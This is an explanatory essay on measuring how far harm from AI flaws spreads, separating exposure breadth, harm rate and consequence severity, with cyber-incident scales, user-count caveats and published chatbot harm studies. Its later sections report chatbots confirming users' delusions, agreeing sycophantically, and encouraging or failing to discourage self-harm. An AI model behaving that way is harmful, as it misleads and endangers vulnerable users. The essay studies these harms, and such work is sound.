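# Exposure breadth and consequence severity: two separate measures of how far harm from an AI flaw spreads

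## Two separate measures: how many are reached and how badly each can be hurt

A flaw in an artificial intelligence (AI) model can reach many people, as when a popular chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a question. It can also affect only a few places, such as a hospital or a power company, where acting on a wrong answer does great damage. *Exposure breadth* measures how many people the model's output reaches, and *consequence severity* measures how much damage follows when something goes wrong. The two need different evidence, and a high value for one can occur with almost any value for the other.

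Cybersecurity already has a public scale meant to cover both measures. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that the insurance industry set up to grade large cyber incidents, opened in February 2025. The first event it assessed in depth was the attack that spring on two retailers, Marks & Spencer (M&S) and the Co-op. The Centre put the cost at £270 million to £440 million, placed the event in Category 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and called it "narrow and deep", according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a ‘Category 2 cyber hurricane’, say UK experts*. Online sales at M&S dropped to essentially nothing. Daily spending was 22% lower at M&S during the incident and 11% lower at the Co-op over the first 30 days. M&S probably bore most of the loss, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. The Centre contrasted the attack with the "shallow and broad"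 CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update disrupted far more businesses at a much smaller cost to each. It had rated that outage Category 3 in a trial run.

### The Centre's matrix

The Centre's technical committee grades an event on a grid with two axes, affected population and financial impact. IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) quotes the Centre's definitions. The affected population is the number of organisations with "a financial impact of £1k or greater to their UK operations", and the financial impact is "the loss to the affected population due to the cyber event". An event with more than 136,000 affected organisations and a loss above £5 billion is a Category 5. Category 1, the lowest, covers losses under £100 million. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Cyber Monitoring Centre begins incident classification work* explains that in practice the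 Centre looks for events that cost more than £100 million, hit several organisations and leave enough data to assess.

The phrase "the loss to the affected population" describes a sum over everyone affected, and the Centre's published estimates are sums of this kind, so the money axis measures total loss. This means the two axes are not independent. If *N* organisations lose an average of *L* pounds each, the grid plots *N* against *N* × *L*. The number of organisations therefore affects both axes, and neither axis shows the average loss per organisation on its own.

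Suppose an attack costs 500 organisations £1 million each, or £500 million in total. If the same attack reaches 5,000 organisations at the same cost to each, the total rises to £5 billion. The event is then higher on both axes, although no single victim loses more. The number of organisations affected also sets a minimum total cost. The population axis counts only organisations that lost at least £1,000, so an event that affects 136,000 of them must cost at least £136 million.

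The average harm per victim is the total loss divided by the number of organisations affected. At the corner of Category 5, this is about £37,000 per organisation, which many large companies would hardly notice. An event with a tenth of that total loss, concentrated on two firms, could ruin both of them. The two events still fall in different places on the grid because the number of organisations affected differs so much, but the money axis alone doesn't measure how badly each victim was hurt.

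This is not a serious flaw in a scale built for insurers, who pay the total and worry about events that strike many clients at once. It also explains a remark in the assessment of the retail attacks, reported in Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event*, that wider disruption in the sector could have raised the category. On this grid, that would be true even if every additional victim had suffered less than M&S did.

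A second complication matters more for AI. The population axis counts organisations that have already lost money, and it leaves out a firm that ran the affected software but lost only £200 or nothing. Ian Birdsey, a lawyer at Clyde & Co, told IT Brew that the grading comes only after the event and so cannot help a victim in advance. A flaw in an AI model that has not yet hurt anyone would not appear on the grid, however many people used the model. Reasoning about such a flaw requires separating the people it could hurt from the people it does hurt.

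### Contacts, harm rate and severity

The unit of exposure is the *contact*, which is one occasion when a person or machine uses a model's output in a conversation, a decision or an automated action. *Exposure breadth* is the number of people, organisations or systems that the output reaches in a stated period, though most of them may come to no harm.

Breadth depends heavily on the unit counted. In May 2023 criminals attacked MOVEit, a file-transfer service, affecting more than 2,000 organisations and exposing the personal data of about 64 million people. Both numbers measure breadth, and they differ by a factor of about 30,000. The Cyber Monitoring Centre judged the cost to the UK economy "close to negligible", according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*. Even careful readers confuse the units. *A Category Three Cyber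 Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025), a favourable assessment of the Centre's work, describes the population axis as the number of citizens affected, whereas the Centre defines it as the number of organisations.

*Harm rate*, the share of contacts in which harm occurs, is separate from both breadth and severity, but in everyday speech people confuse it with one or the other. "Widespread" can mean that many people use the faulty product or that a large share of its users get hurt. "Dangerous" can mean that a system fails often or that it seldom fails but kills someone when it does.

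A hypothetical travel chatbot has 10 million contacts a month and harms someone in 1 of every 100,000. A hypothetical tool that screens benefit claims has 1,000 contacts a month and harms someone in 1 of every 10. Each produces 100 harmful contacts a month, although the chatbot has 10,000 times as many contacts and a harm rate 10,000 times lower. A report that "100 people were harmed" would fit both systems, and it would not show whether those people missed a train or lost the money they lived on. The systems also need different remedies, because restricting access to the chatbot would inconvenience a great many people for each harm it prevented, while the screening tool is plainly unfit for use as it stands.

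The Centre's affected population combines breadth and harm rate by multiplying, roughly, the number of exposed organisations by the share of them that lost £1,000 or more. The figure is useful for adding up the cost of a disaster, but it cannot show whether a fault reached few organisations and harmed nearly all of them or reached many and harmed few.

A harm rate can be measured per contact or per person, and the two differ when people use a product more than once. Suppose a model harms its user in 1 contact out of 10,000 (the figures are again invented). If failures are independent of one another, someone who uses it 300 times a year has a 1 − (0.9999)³⁰⁰ chance, or about 3%, of being harmed at least once that year. The same product can therefore have a harm rate of 0.01% per contact and about 3% per person per year, so a published rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is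 a share of contacts or of people.

*Consequence severity* is how much damage is done when a contact goes wrong. Money is the most convenient measure, and the Cyber Monitoring Centre relies on it. Its totals include business interruption, data restoration, extortion and knock-on losses, but they leave out fines, legal liability and effects on individuals, partly because those figures are not available soon after an event, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* explains.

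A grade based on economic cost and the share of people affected can miss serious harm to individuals. One example is the June 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory that tests blood for London hospitals and surgeries. The Centre put the economic cost between £100 million and £1 billion, with less than 0.1% of the population affected, and rated the attack Category 2, the same grade that the retail attacks got a year later. Yet at least two patients suffered long-term harm, according to a security executive quoted in *A Cyber-Richter Scale* (Muncaster, 2025). Ciaran Martin, who chairs the committee that grades the events, said at the Centre's launch that he would still describe Synnovis as one of the most impactful attacks that Britain had recently seen.

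Martin's remark is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to AI. A wrong medical answer may cause almost no financial loss but serious harm to health. Any statement about severity therefore needs a unit, whether money, injuries or days without a service. Converting one unit into another requires a judgement about what matters, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Martin told Computer Weekly that he thinks most people would rather lose their personal data than lose access to medical care.

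With all three quantities in hand, *expected harm* is simply contacts times harm rate times mean severity, the average total over a period.

### Direct and indirect exposure

Breadth includes both direct and indirect exposure. People have *direct exposure* when they use a model themselves, and *indirect exposure* when they depend on a person or system that uses one. If a doctor asks a model about a drug dose, the doctor is directly exposed to its errors, while the patient who takes the drug is indirectly exposed and may not know that a model was involved.

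The group harmed indirectly can be much larger than the group harmed directly. In August 2025 attackers struck the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Production stopped for several weeks, and losses spread across thousands of suppliers and dealerships, according to *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025), a notice from the NFDA, the trade body for franchised car dealers. The Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and placed the event in Category 3. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports that the Centre counted more than 5,000 other organisations harmed, all of which a tally of attacked companies would have left out.

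How much an indirectly exposed person suffers depends partly on whether they have alternatives. Suppliers to M&S struggled to reroute their goods, especially those needing cold storage, because many made M&S own-label products or worked under exclusive contracts. In parts of the Scottish Highlands and Islands, the Co-op is often the only grocery chain with a shop, so empty shelves affected residents more than they would have in a city. Computer Weekly reports both findings from the Centre's assessment. Neither the suppliers nor the residents had any contact with the computers that failed. Similarly, when a supplier, a surgery or a government office uses an AI model, the number of people affected by its answers can differ from the number who type questions into it.

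### Older vocabularies for the same distinctions

Disaster researchers made these distinctions long before anyone needed them for software. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction defines a *hazard* as a process or event that may cause harm, such as a flood or an earthquake. *Exposure* is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can strike. *Vulnerability* is the set of conditions that make them susceptible to damage. Two towns of equal size on the same fault line have the same hazard and exposure, but if one is built of unreinforced brick and the other of reinforced concrete, the brick town is more vulnerable and more of its people will die in an earthquake.

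A flaw in an AI model corresponds to the hazard, and exposure breadth corresponds to exposure. Vulnerability has no single counterpart because it affects both the harm rate and the severity. Users who check an answer before acting on it lower the harm rate, while a patient's frailty makes a wrong dose more severe. Disaster researchers can often combine the two effects in one term, but separating them helps with AI because checking a model's output and limiting what it may control are different safeguards.

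The disaster vocabulary also exposes a weakness in the Cyber Monitoring Centre's favourite comparison, the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale, which Muncaster reports was the inspiration for its own. Saffir-Simpson grades wind speed, a property of the hazard alone, so a hurricane can be a Category 5 even if it stays at sea and damages no houses. The Centre instead grades damage, so a severe hazard that causes none cannot rank high on its scale.

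Human rights practice has a second set of terms, which can be misleading. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of their impacts by "scale, scope and irremediable character". In the UN human rights office's interpretive guide, *scale* means how grave the impact is for those affected, and *scope* means how many people are affected. *Irremediability* concerns how far those people can be restored to a situation at least as good as before.

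Technology companies use "scale" in nearly the opposite sense. A model that runs "at scale" has many users, which would be a matter of scope under the Guiding Principles. An engineer and a human rights lawyer could therefore both call a problem "large in scale" and mean different things.

"Severity" needs the same care. In the Guiding Principles it is the umbrella term, and the number of people affected is one of the things that can make an impact severe. Consequence severity is narrower, and corresponds to scale together with irremediability, with scope left out. The UN guide adds that an impact need not have more than one of the three characteristics to count as severe. A grave injury to one person can qualify, and so can a lesser harm to very many, which is a different rule from multiplying the two together. (Legislators have written definitions of their own.)

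Whether a harm can be undone should be assessed separately from its cost, because a money figure alone would hide the difference. A wrongly refused loan and a wrongly deleted archive might cost the same on the day, but the bank can reverse its refusal the following week, while nobody can restore an archive that has no copy.

### Four combinations

The table below divides exposure breadth and consequence severity into low and high, giving four cells. The examples are invented, and the placement of the dividing lines is a matter of choice. The table does not show harm rate, since the error in any cell might occur in one contact in ten or one in a billion.

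| | Mild: little damage when a contact goes wrong | Severe: great damage when a contact goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide: output reaches very many people** | A popular chatbot gives the wrong release year for a film. | A popular chatbot tells people who describe the symptoms of a heart attack that they can wait until morning. |
| **Narrow: output reaches few people or systems** | One firm's note-taking tool puts the wrong speaker's name in the minutes of a meeting. | One hospital's dosing tool sets an infusion pump to ten times the right dose. |

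## What a user count measures and what it leaves out

The usual evidence for exposure breadth is a headline user count, which for chatbots is nearly always the number of *weekly active users*. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI said its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying customers, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a Bloomberg report. The weekly count has risen twelvefold from 100 million in November 2023, but it gives only a loose idea of how many people a particular flaw in the model could hurt.

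### What makes a user active

A weekly active user is an account that took a qualifying action at least once in a seven-day period. The company chooses the action, which might be sending a message, signing in or just opening the app, and a looser choice gives a larger total. Counts can also cover different populations. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* covers people who were active in the seven days before the start of a month and excludes anyone under 18, so its users may not be the same group as those in the headline count.

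A weekly user count includes each person once, no matter how much they use AI. Someone who asks for one synonym that week adds as much to the total as a programmer who sends a hundred messages a day. Economists call the number of people who use a thing its *extensive margin* and the amount each of them uses it the *intensive margin*. A weekly count measures only the extensive margin. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor last updated in November 2026, only about a quarter of AI users report using AI daily.

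A user count also measures accounts rather than people. A consultant with one account for work and another for home counts twice, while a family that shares a login counts once. The first error makes the count too high and the second makes it too low, and nobody outside the company can tell which is larger.

A user count depends heavily on the length of the period it covers. Suppose a product has 10 people who use it every day and 40 who each use it once every four weeks, spread evenly over the month. Its weekly count is about 20 and its monthly count is 50. Partly for this reason, ChatGPT reached "a billion users" several times in 2026. Its app had a billion monthly users in May, but ChatGPT's weekly count was still below a billion in late July, as PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports. The headline of BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than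 1 billion active users* (2026), published two days later, gives no period. Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* distinguishes the weekly billion for ChatGPT itself from an earlier billion that covered OpenAI's models across other companies' products.

Adding up the counts for different products doesn't work either. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app and Meta claims more than a billion for Meta AI, but OpenAI reports weekly users. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing the figures directly for this reason. Even if all three companies used the same period, a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would be counted twice. Each company's records cover only its own product, so the overlap can't be calculated from them. It is probably large, since PYMNTS found that 83% of AI users had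 tried ChatGPT at least once. The three figures sum to about 3.2 billion, but the true number of people could easily be half that.

### People the count misses

Many people use OpenAI's models without using ChatGPT. Other companies pay to send their customers' requests to the models, and ChatGPT's user count includes those customers only if they also use ChatGPT. Cursor, a programming tool that has run on models from several AI companies, claims a million daily users, according to *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project. A flaw in one of those models could reach a Cursor user who had never opened a chatbot.

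People who have not chosen to use AI can still encounter it on search pages. Google places answers from its Gemini models above many of its ordinary results, and someone looking up a medicine may read the AI answer and then close the page. Google said in March 2025 that it handled about 14 billion searches a day, while ChatGPT received about 2.6 billion messages a day that June. If one search in ten led someone to read an AI answer (a made-up share for illustration), people would read 1.4 billion of them a day, more than half the number of messages ChatGPT received.

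The count also leaves out people with only indirect exposure, such as the patients of a doctor who consults ChatGPT. Finding them requires listing the places where people rely on a model.

### From users to relevant exposure

A user count therefore misses some of the people a model reaches, but for almost any particular flaw it is still far too high, because most contacts with the model could never trigger the flaw. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur and, following epidemiologists, estimates it separately from the harm. It starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Without such a question, an analyst can't tell whether a system has become more dangerous or more people have started to use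 it.

For a flaw in a chatbot, five numbers lead from the headline to the *relevant exposure*, meaning the contacts in which the flaw could actually do harm:

relevant exposure = users × contacts per user × share running the flawed version × share in which the flaw can matter × share relied on without checking

Each share is a fraction of what remains after the earlier steps, so the last one is the share of *relevant* answers that people act on without checking. The share across all answers may be quite different. Suppose one version of a popular model sometimes gives dangerous advice about combining two common medicines. The values below are invented.

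| Step | Invented value | What remains each week |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1 billion | 1 billion users |
| Contacts per user per week | 20 | 20 billion contacts |
| Share running the flawed version | 10% | 2 billion contacts |
| Share in which the flaw can matter (questions about the two medicines) | 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 contacts |
| Share relied on without checking | 30% | 60,000 contacts |

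If the flawed version gives the dangerous answer in 5% of those 60,000 contacts, and everyone who acts on it comes to harm, there are 3,000 harmful contacts a week. The harm rate across the whole product is about 1 in 6.7 million contacts, which sounds negligible. Among people who ask about the two medicines, use the flawed version and don't check the answer, the rate is 1 in 20. Both rates are correct, so a company could accurately publish the lower one even if a regulator was worried about the higher one.

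Suppose instead that the flaw is a tendency to agree with whatever the user already believes, and that it could matter in one contact in five. With the user count and every other value unchanged, relevant exposure rises from 60,000 contacts a week to 120 million.

The third step is easy to get wrong because it requires the share of contacts, while companies more often publish the share of users. If the 10% of users on the flawed version account for 40% of all contacts, relevant exposure in the medicine example is 240,000 contacts rather than 60,000.

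These estimates are also rough because, even if the number of users is exact, the other four values are guesses. If each were off by a factor of two, and all four errors went the same way, the answer would be off by a factor of 16. Independent errors partly cancel, and under the log-normal model that Mengesha and colleagues use for such quantities, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power √4, or 4. The 60,000 contacts then become a range from 15,000 to 240,000. When experts can't narrow a plausible range to within a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate at all, which is sensible because such figures are easy to produce and hard to retract.

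### How much people use the models, and for what

Public data can fill in some of the five values. The fullest source on contacts is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, who include OpenAI economists and outside academics. In June 2025, people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, up from 451 million a year earlier. With about 700 million weekly users, that is roughly 26 messages per user per week. The number of contacts is lower, since one conversation can contain many messages.

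The average doesn't show how unevenly messages are distributed across users. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of them, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that messages also grew faster than weekly users over that year. Tracking exposure by user count alone would therefore have underestimated its growth.

The split between free and paying customers is a starting point for estimating what share of users run a given version. Asianet Newsable reports that in summer 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for its free and cheapest plans and gave subscribers to its more expensive plans GPT-5.6 Sol. About 8% of weekly users pay, according to OpenAI's December figures, so a flaw found only in Sol would reach a small minority of accounts, though perhaps a larger share of contacts. Old versions can also stay in use. Epoch AI's *After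 the ChatGPT Moment* found that developers who paid for Anthropic's models through one marketplace moved almost entirely to the newest within two months, whereas an older Gemini model remained Google's most popular after several successors had come out.

Whether a flaw can matter depends partly on what people use the model for. Chatterji and colleagues classified nearly 80% of conversations as practical guidance, seeking information or writing. In a second classification, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked the model to produce something, and 11% were personal expression or play. About 30% of use was for work. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that roughly one message in ten involved tutoring, so even a flaw confined to tutoring could have affected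 some 250 million messages a day.

The study doesn't cover business plans, where people may build the model's output into products and decisions. The sample it classified also left out minors, logged-out users and people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. More importantly, chat records don't include what users do afterwards. They can show that someone asked about a medicine, but not whether that person then rang a pharmacist. Usage data are therefore least helpful for estimating the last of the five values, the share relied on without checking.

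Surveys of workers also measure intensity. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 how much they use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used it for work in the previous week, but AI assisted only 6.3% of all working hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Respondents' estimates of the time saved came to 2.2% of hours.

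Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that the 6.3% figure includes non-users, who contribute zero assisted hours. If users work about as long as everyone else, dividing 6.3% by the share of people who use AI suggests that it assists roughly 16% of users' work hours, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week. The same calculation for late 2024, when the share of users was 28.2% and the share of assisted hours was 4.1%, gives about 15%. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, since average use per user rose only modestly.

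### The dispute over whether user counts overstate diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that user counts have badly misled people about the speed of AI's *diffusion*, the process by which people and organisations take up a technology and change how they work. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but people take years to learn to use it well and reorganise work around it.

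Their most striking example is "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered them, fewer than 1% of users used one on a given day. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, carries a more detailed version, with figures of under 1% for free users and under 7% for paying users. In either version, someone who assumed that a flaw in those models had affected every ChatGPT user would have overestimated its reach by a factor of more than ten.

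Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize a popular chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. They argue that two months of curiosity reveal little about lasting use, and that a year later the total had apparently only doubled. That comparison may mix monthly and weekly users. The 100 million of January 2023 was an estimate of monthly users by the bank UBS, whereas the 200 million that OpenAI announced in August 2024 was a weekly count, as the table in IT之家 shows. If those are the two figures, the number of users more than doubled. The number has since grown sixfold.

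The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. An average person spends a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon transformed shopping. An official could get a tariff schedule from a chatbot in a single session. The group mentions press speculation that this happened with American tariffs in 2025, but the government denied it, so the example illustrates the argument without proving it. The group adds that cautious institutions do not determine how fast chatbots are adopted, because individual doctors, lawyers and officials can use one without waiting for their employers' approval.

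Epoch AI disputes the claim of slow adoption more directly. It estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly within two years of its release and 30% about six months later, and that ChatGPT spread faster than almost any earlier technology. It also estimates that text processed per user grew more than tenfold over 2024. Longer answers from the models might explain part of that growth, and surveys of how often people used AI gave mixed results.

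Later data partly support both sides. The 6.3% of working hours in 2026 is nearly twice the top of the range in the original essay, so the AI Futures Project was right to expect a rise. But the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of newer work by Bick and his co-authors, calls adoption "widespread but shallow": fewer than 3% of tasks have an adoption rate of at least 50% among the workers who perform them. Adoption for prescribing medical treatments, where privacy rules and the harm from errors weigh heavily, is also well below predictions. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people are slower to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences.

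The reply's strongest point for estimating harm is its distinction between time spent using AI and the consequences of that use. Hours of use improve on a user count because they capture intensity, but a minute spent choosing a drug dose can be more dangerous than an hour spent polishing emails. Better evidence would distinguish between kinds of use, as Narayanan and Kapoor do for doctors. They observe that a survey in which most doctors use AI includes those who use it to transcribe notes, and that only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The AI Futures Project cites another study, in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The gap is too wide to be due to chance and probably reflects different samples and questions. Neither figure measures how often a doctor changed a treatment because of the answer, or whether anyone checked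 the answer first.

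## Measured rates of harm in mass-use chatbots

Companies that run chatbots can analyse users' conversations, which comes closer to measuring a rate of harm than surveys of who uses AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have each published rates from such analyses. Both sets concern users' mental health and judgement, and most of the figures measure the opportunity for harm rather than harm itself.

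### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and another 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 1.2 million with strong attachment. Because some people belong to more than one group, the last two groups together could contain anywhere from 1.2 million to 2.4 million people, although Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions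 of people" showing emotional dependence or plans for self-harm.

These are estimates of how many users are in distress, and they don't show that the model caused it. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are thinking about suicide, and some of them will tell a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in ChatGPT for months, hid the extent of her suffering from her family and therapist, and died by suicide in February 2025. Software that detects signs of suicidal intent would flag conversations like hers whether the chatbot had comforted her or made things worse.

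The 0.15% figure helps estimate relevant exposure, the share of use in which a flaw can matter. Calculating a harm rate also requires knowing how often the model responds badly to these users and how often a bad response leaves someone worse off.

Even the estimate of distress is uncertain, because the signs are rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that the detection system finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It then flags about 0.15% of all users, and nearly half of those are false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.14% of everyone else, the total would rise to 0.22%, even though no more users were planning suicide. OpenAI did not publish the system's false-alarm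 rate or the share of real cases it misses, and warned that its estimates might change materially.

The rate also depends on whether messages or users are counted. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users. At the June 2025 average of 26 messages per user per week, that is nearly four flagged messages a week for each flagged user. A weekly share of users also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. Signs of suicidal planning appeared in 0.15% of users each week, so the yearly share would also be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week.

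OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced responses that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in real conversations about self-harm and suicide. It did not publish the share of these responses before or after the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users had one such conversation a week, there would still be 42,000 bad conversations a week in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

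Test scores can't fill this gap. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it cautioned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. Scores also depend heavily on the test. In Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.7% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 78% of longer test conversations and 73% of tests where it had to continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good response, and the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

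In August 2026, NPR applied the 2025 estimate of 0.15% to 900 million users and got 1.35 million people a week. The same share of the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI has since claimed would be 1.8 million. However, the models, the users and the detection system have all changed since the estimate, so the share may have changed too.

OpenAI's first report on teenage users, in October 2026, measured how long they used ChatGPT, not their distress. Teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen test accounts it had set up as teenagers. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.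 OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough. Its tests can reveal a fault, but they included far too few accounts to estimate how often it affects real families.

### What Claude did in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring harm because it rated the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their own values. They rated the first of these, which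 they call *reality distortion potential*, as mild if Claude let a minor factual error pass and severe if Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

The researchers used Anthropic's own models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. It also summarised the flagged conversations, and the researchers grouped similar summaries to find common patterns without exposing any one user's chat.

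The study found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 in every 100 million. In many of these, Claude had emphatically agreed with users who believed that a conspiracy was persecuting them or that they were divine. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

The 0.076% severe rate is approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but by that measure a conversation that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe would count as agreement, and the severe rate depends on the boundary between those two levels. The first screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise or assuming that other companies' chatbots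 have the same rates.

A severe rating describes only what could happen. For every conversation rated moderate or severe, the researchers also looked for evidence that the user had come to believe something false or had acted in a way they regretted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of all conversations, or 48,000 in every 100 million. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to go against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% would not give the share of severe cases that led to harm, because some of the actual cases were in conversations rated only moderate.

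Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low. A user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so, and most users who adopted false beliefs showed no sign of doubting them. This is plausible, but false positives could inflate the estimates. If the model wrongly flagged actual reality distortion in one conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would account for the entire measured rate of 0.048%.

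The risk varied widely by subject. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. Relationship conversations could therefore produce as many problem cases as software conversations with an eighth of the traffic.

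A change in the mix of uses can also lower the overall rate without any use becoming safer. A chatbot might have 40 million software conversations a month, of which 0.5% are problematic, and 60 million others, of which 3% are, for an overall rate of 2%. If software conversations double and the risk in each kind of conversation stays the same, the overall rate falls to about 1.6%, even though there are 200,000 more problematic conversations a month.

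The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, especially after May, but the researchers could not determine why. The models had changed, but the mix of people who left ratings may have changed too, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users also gave a higher share of thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations overall, so training models on those ratings could make the problem worse.

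### Separating more harm from more use

Public records of AI incidents are even harder to interpret than the companies' own data. A count of incidents depends not only on exposure and the harm rate but also on how likely anyone is to report the harm, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

A rise in the count could come from any of the three. Their search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, gives an extreme example. They looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. For 2024 they found two entries, covering two cases of harm. For 2025 they found twelve entries, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Almost all of the increase came from two entries. One was about chatbot characters that appeared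 to promote harm, and the other was about OpenAI's estimates of suicidal users, which were counted as thousands of harmful conversations. In a similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, they found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates and general reports.

For their own estimates, Mengesha and colleagues defined exposure as the number of conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They defined harm as the number of those conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

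| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful responses per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 times |

On these estimates, each such conversation became much safer even as harmful responses rose by 1.6 million. The framework sorts trends of this kind into four *trajectories*:

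| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

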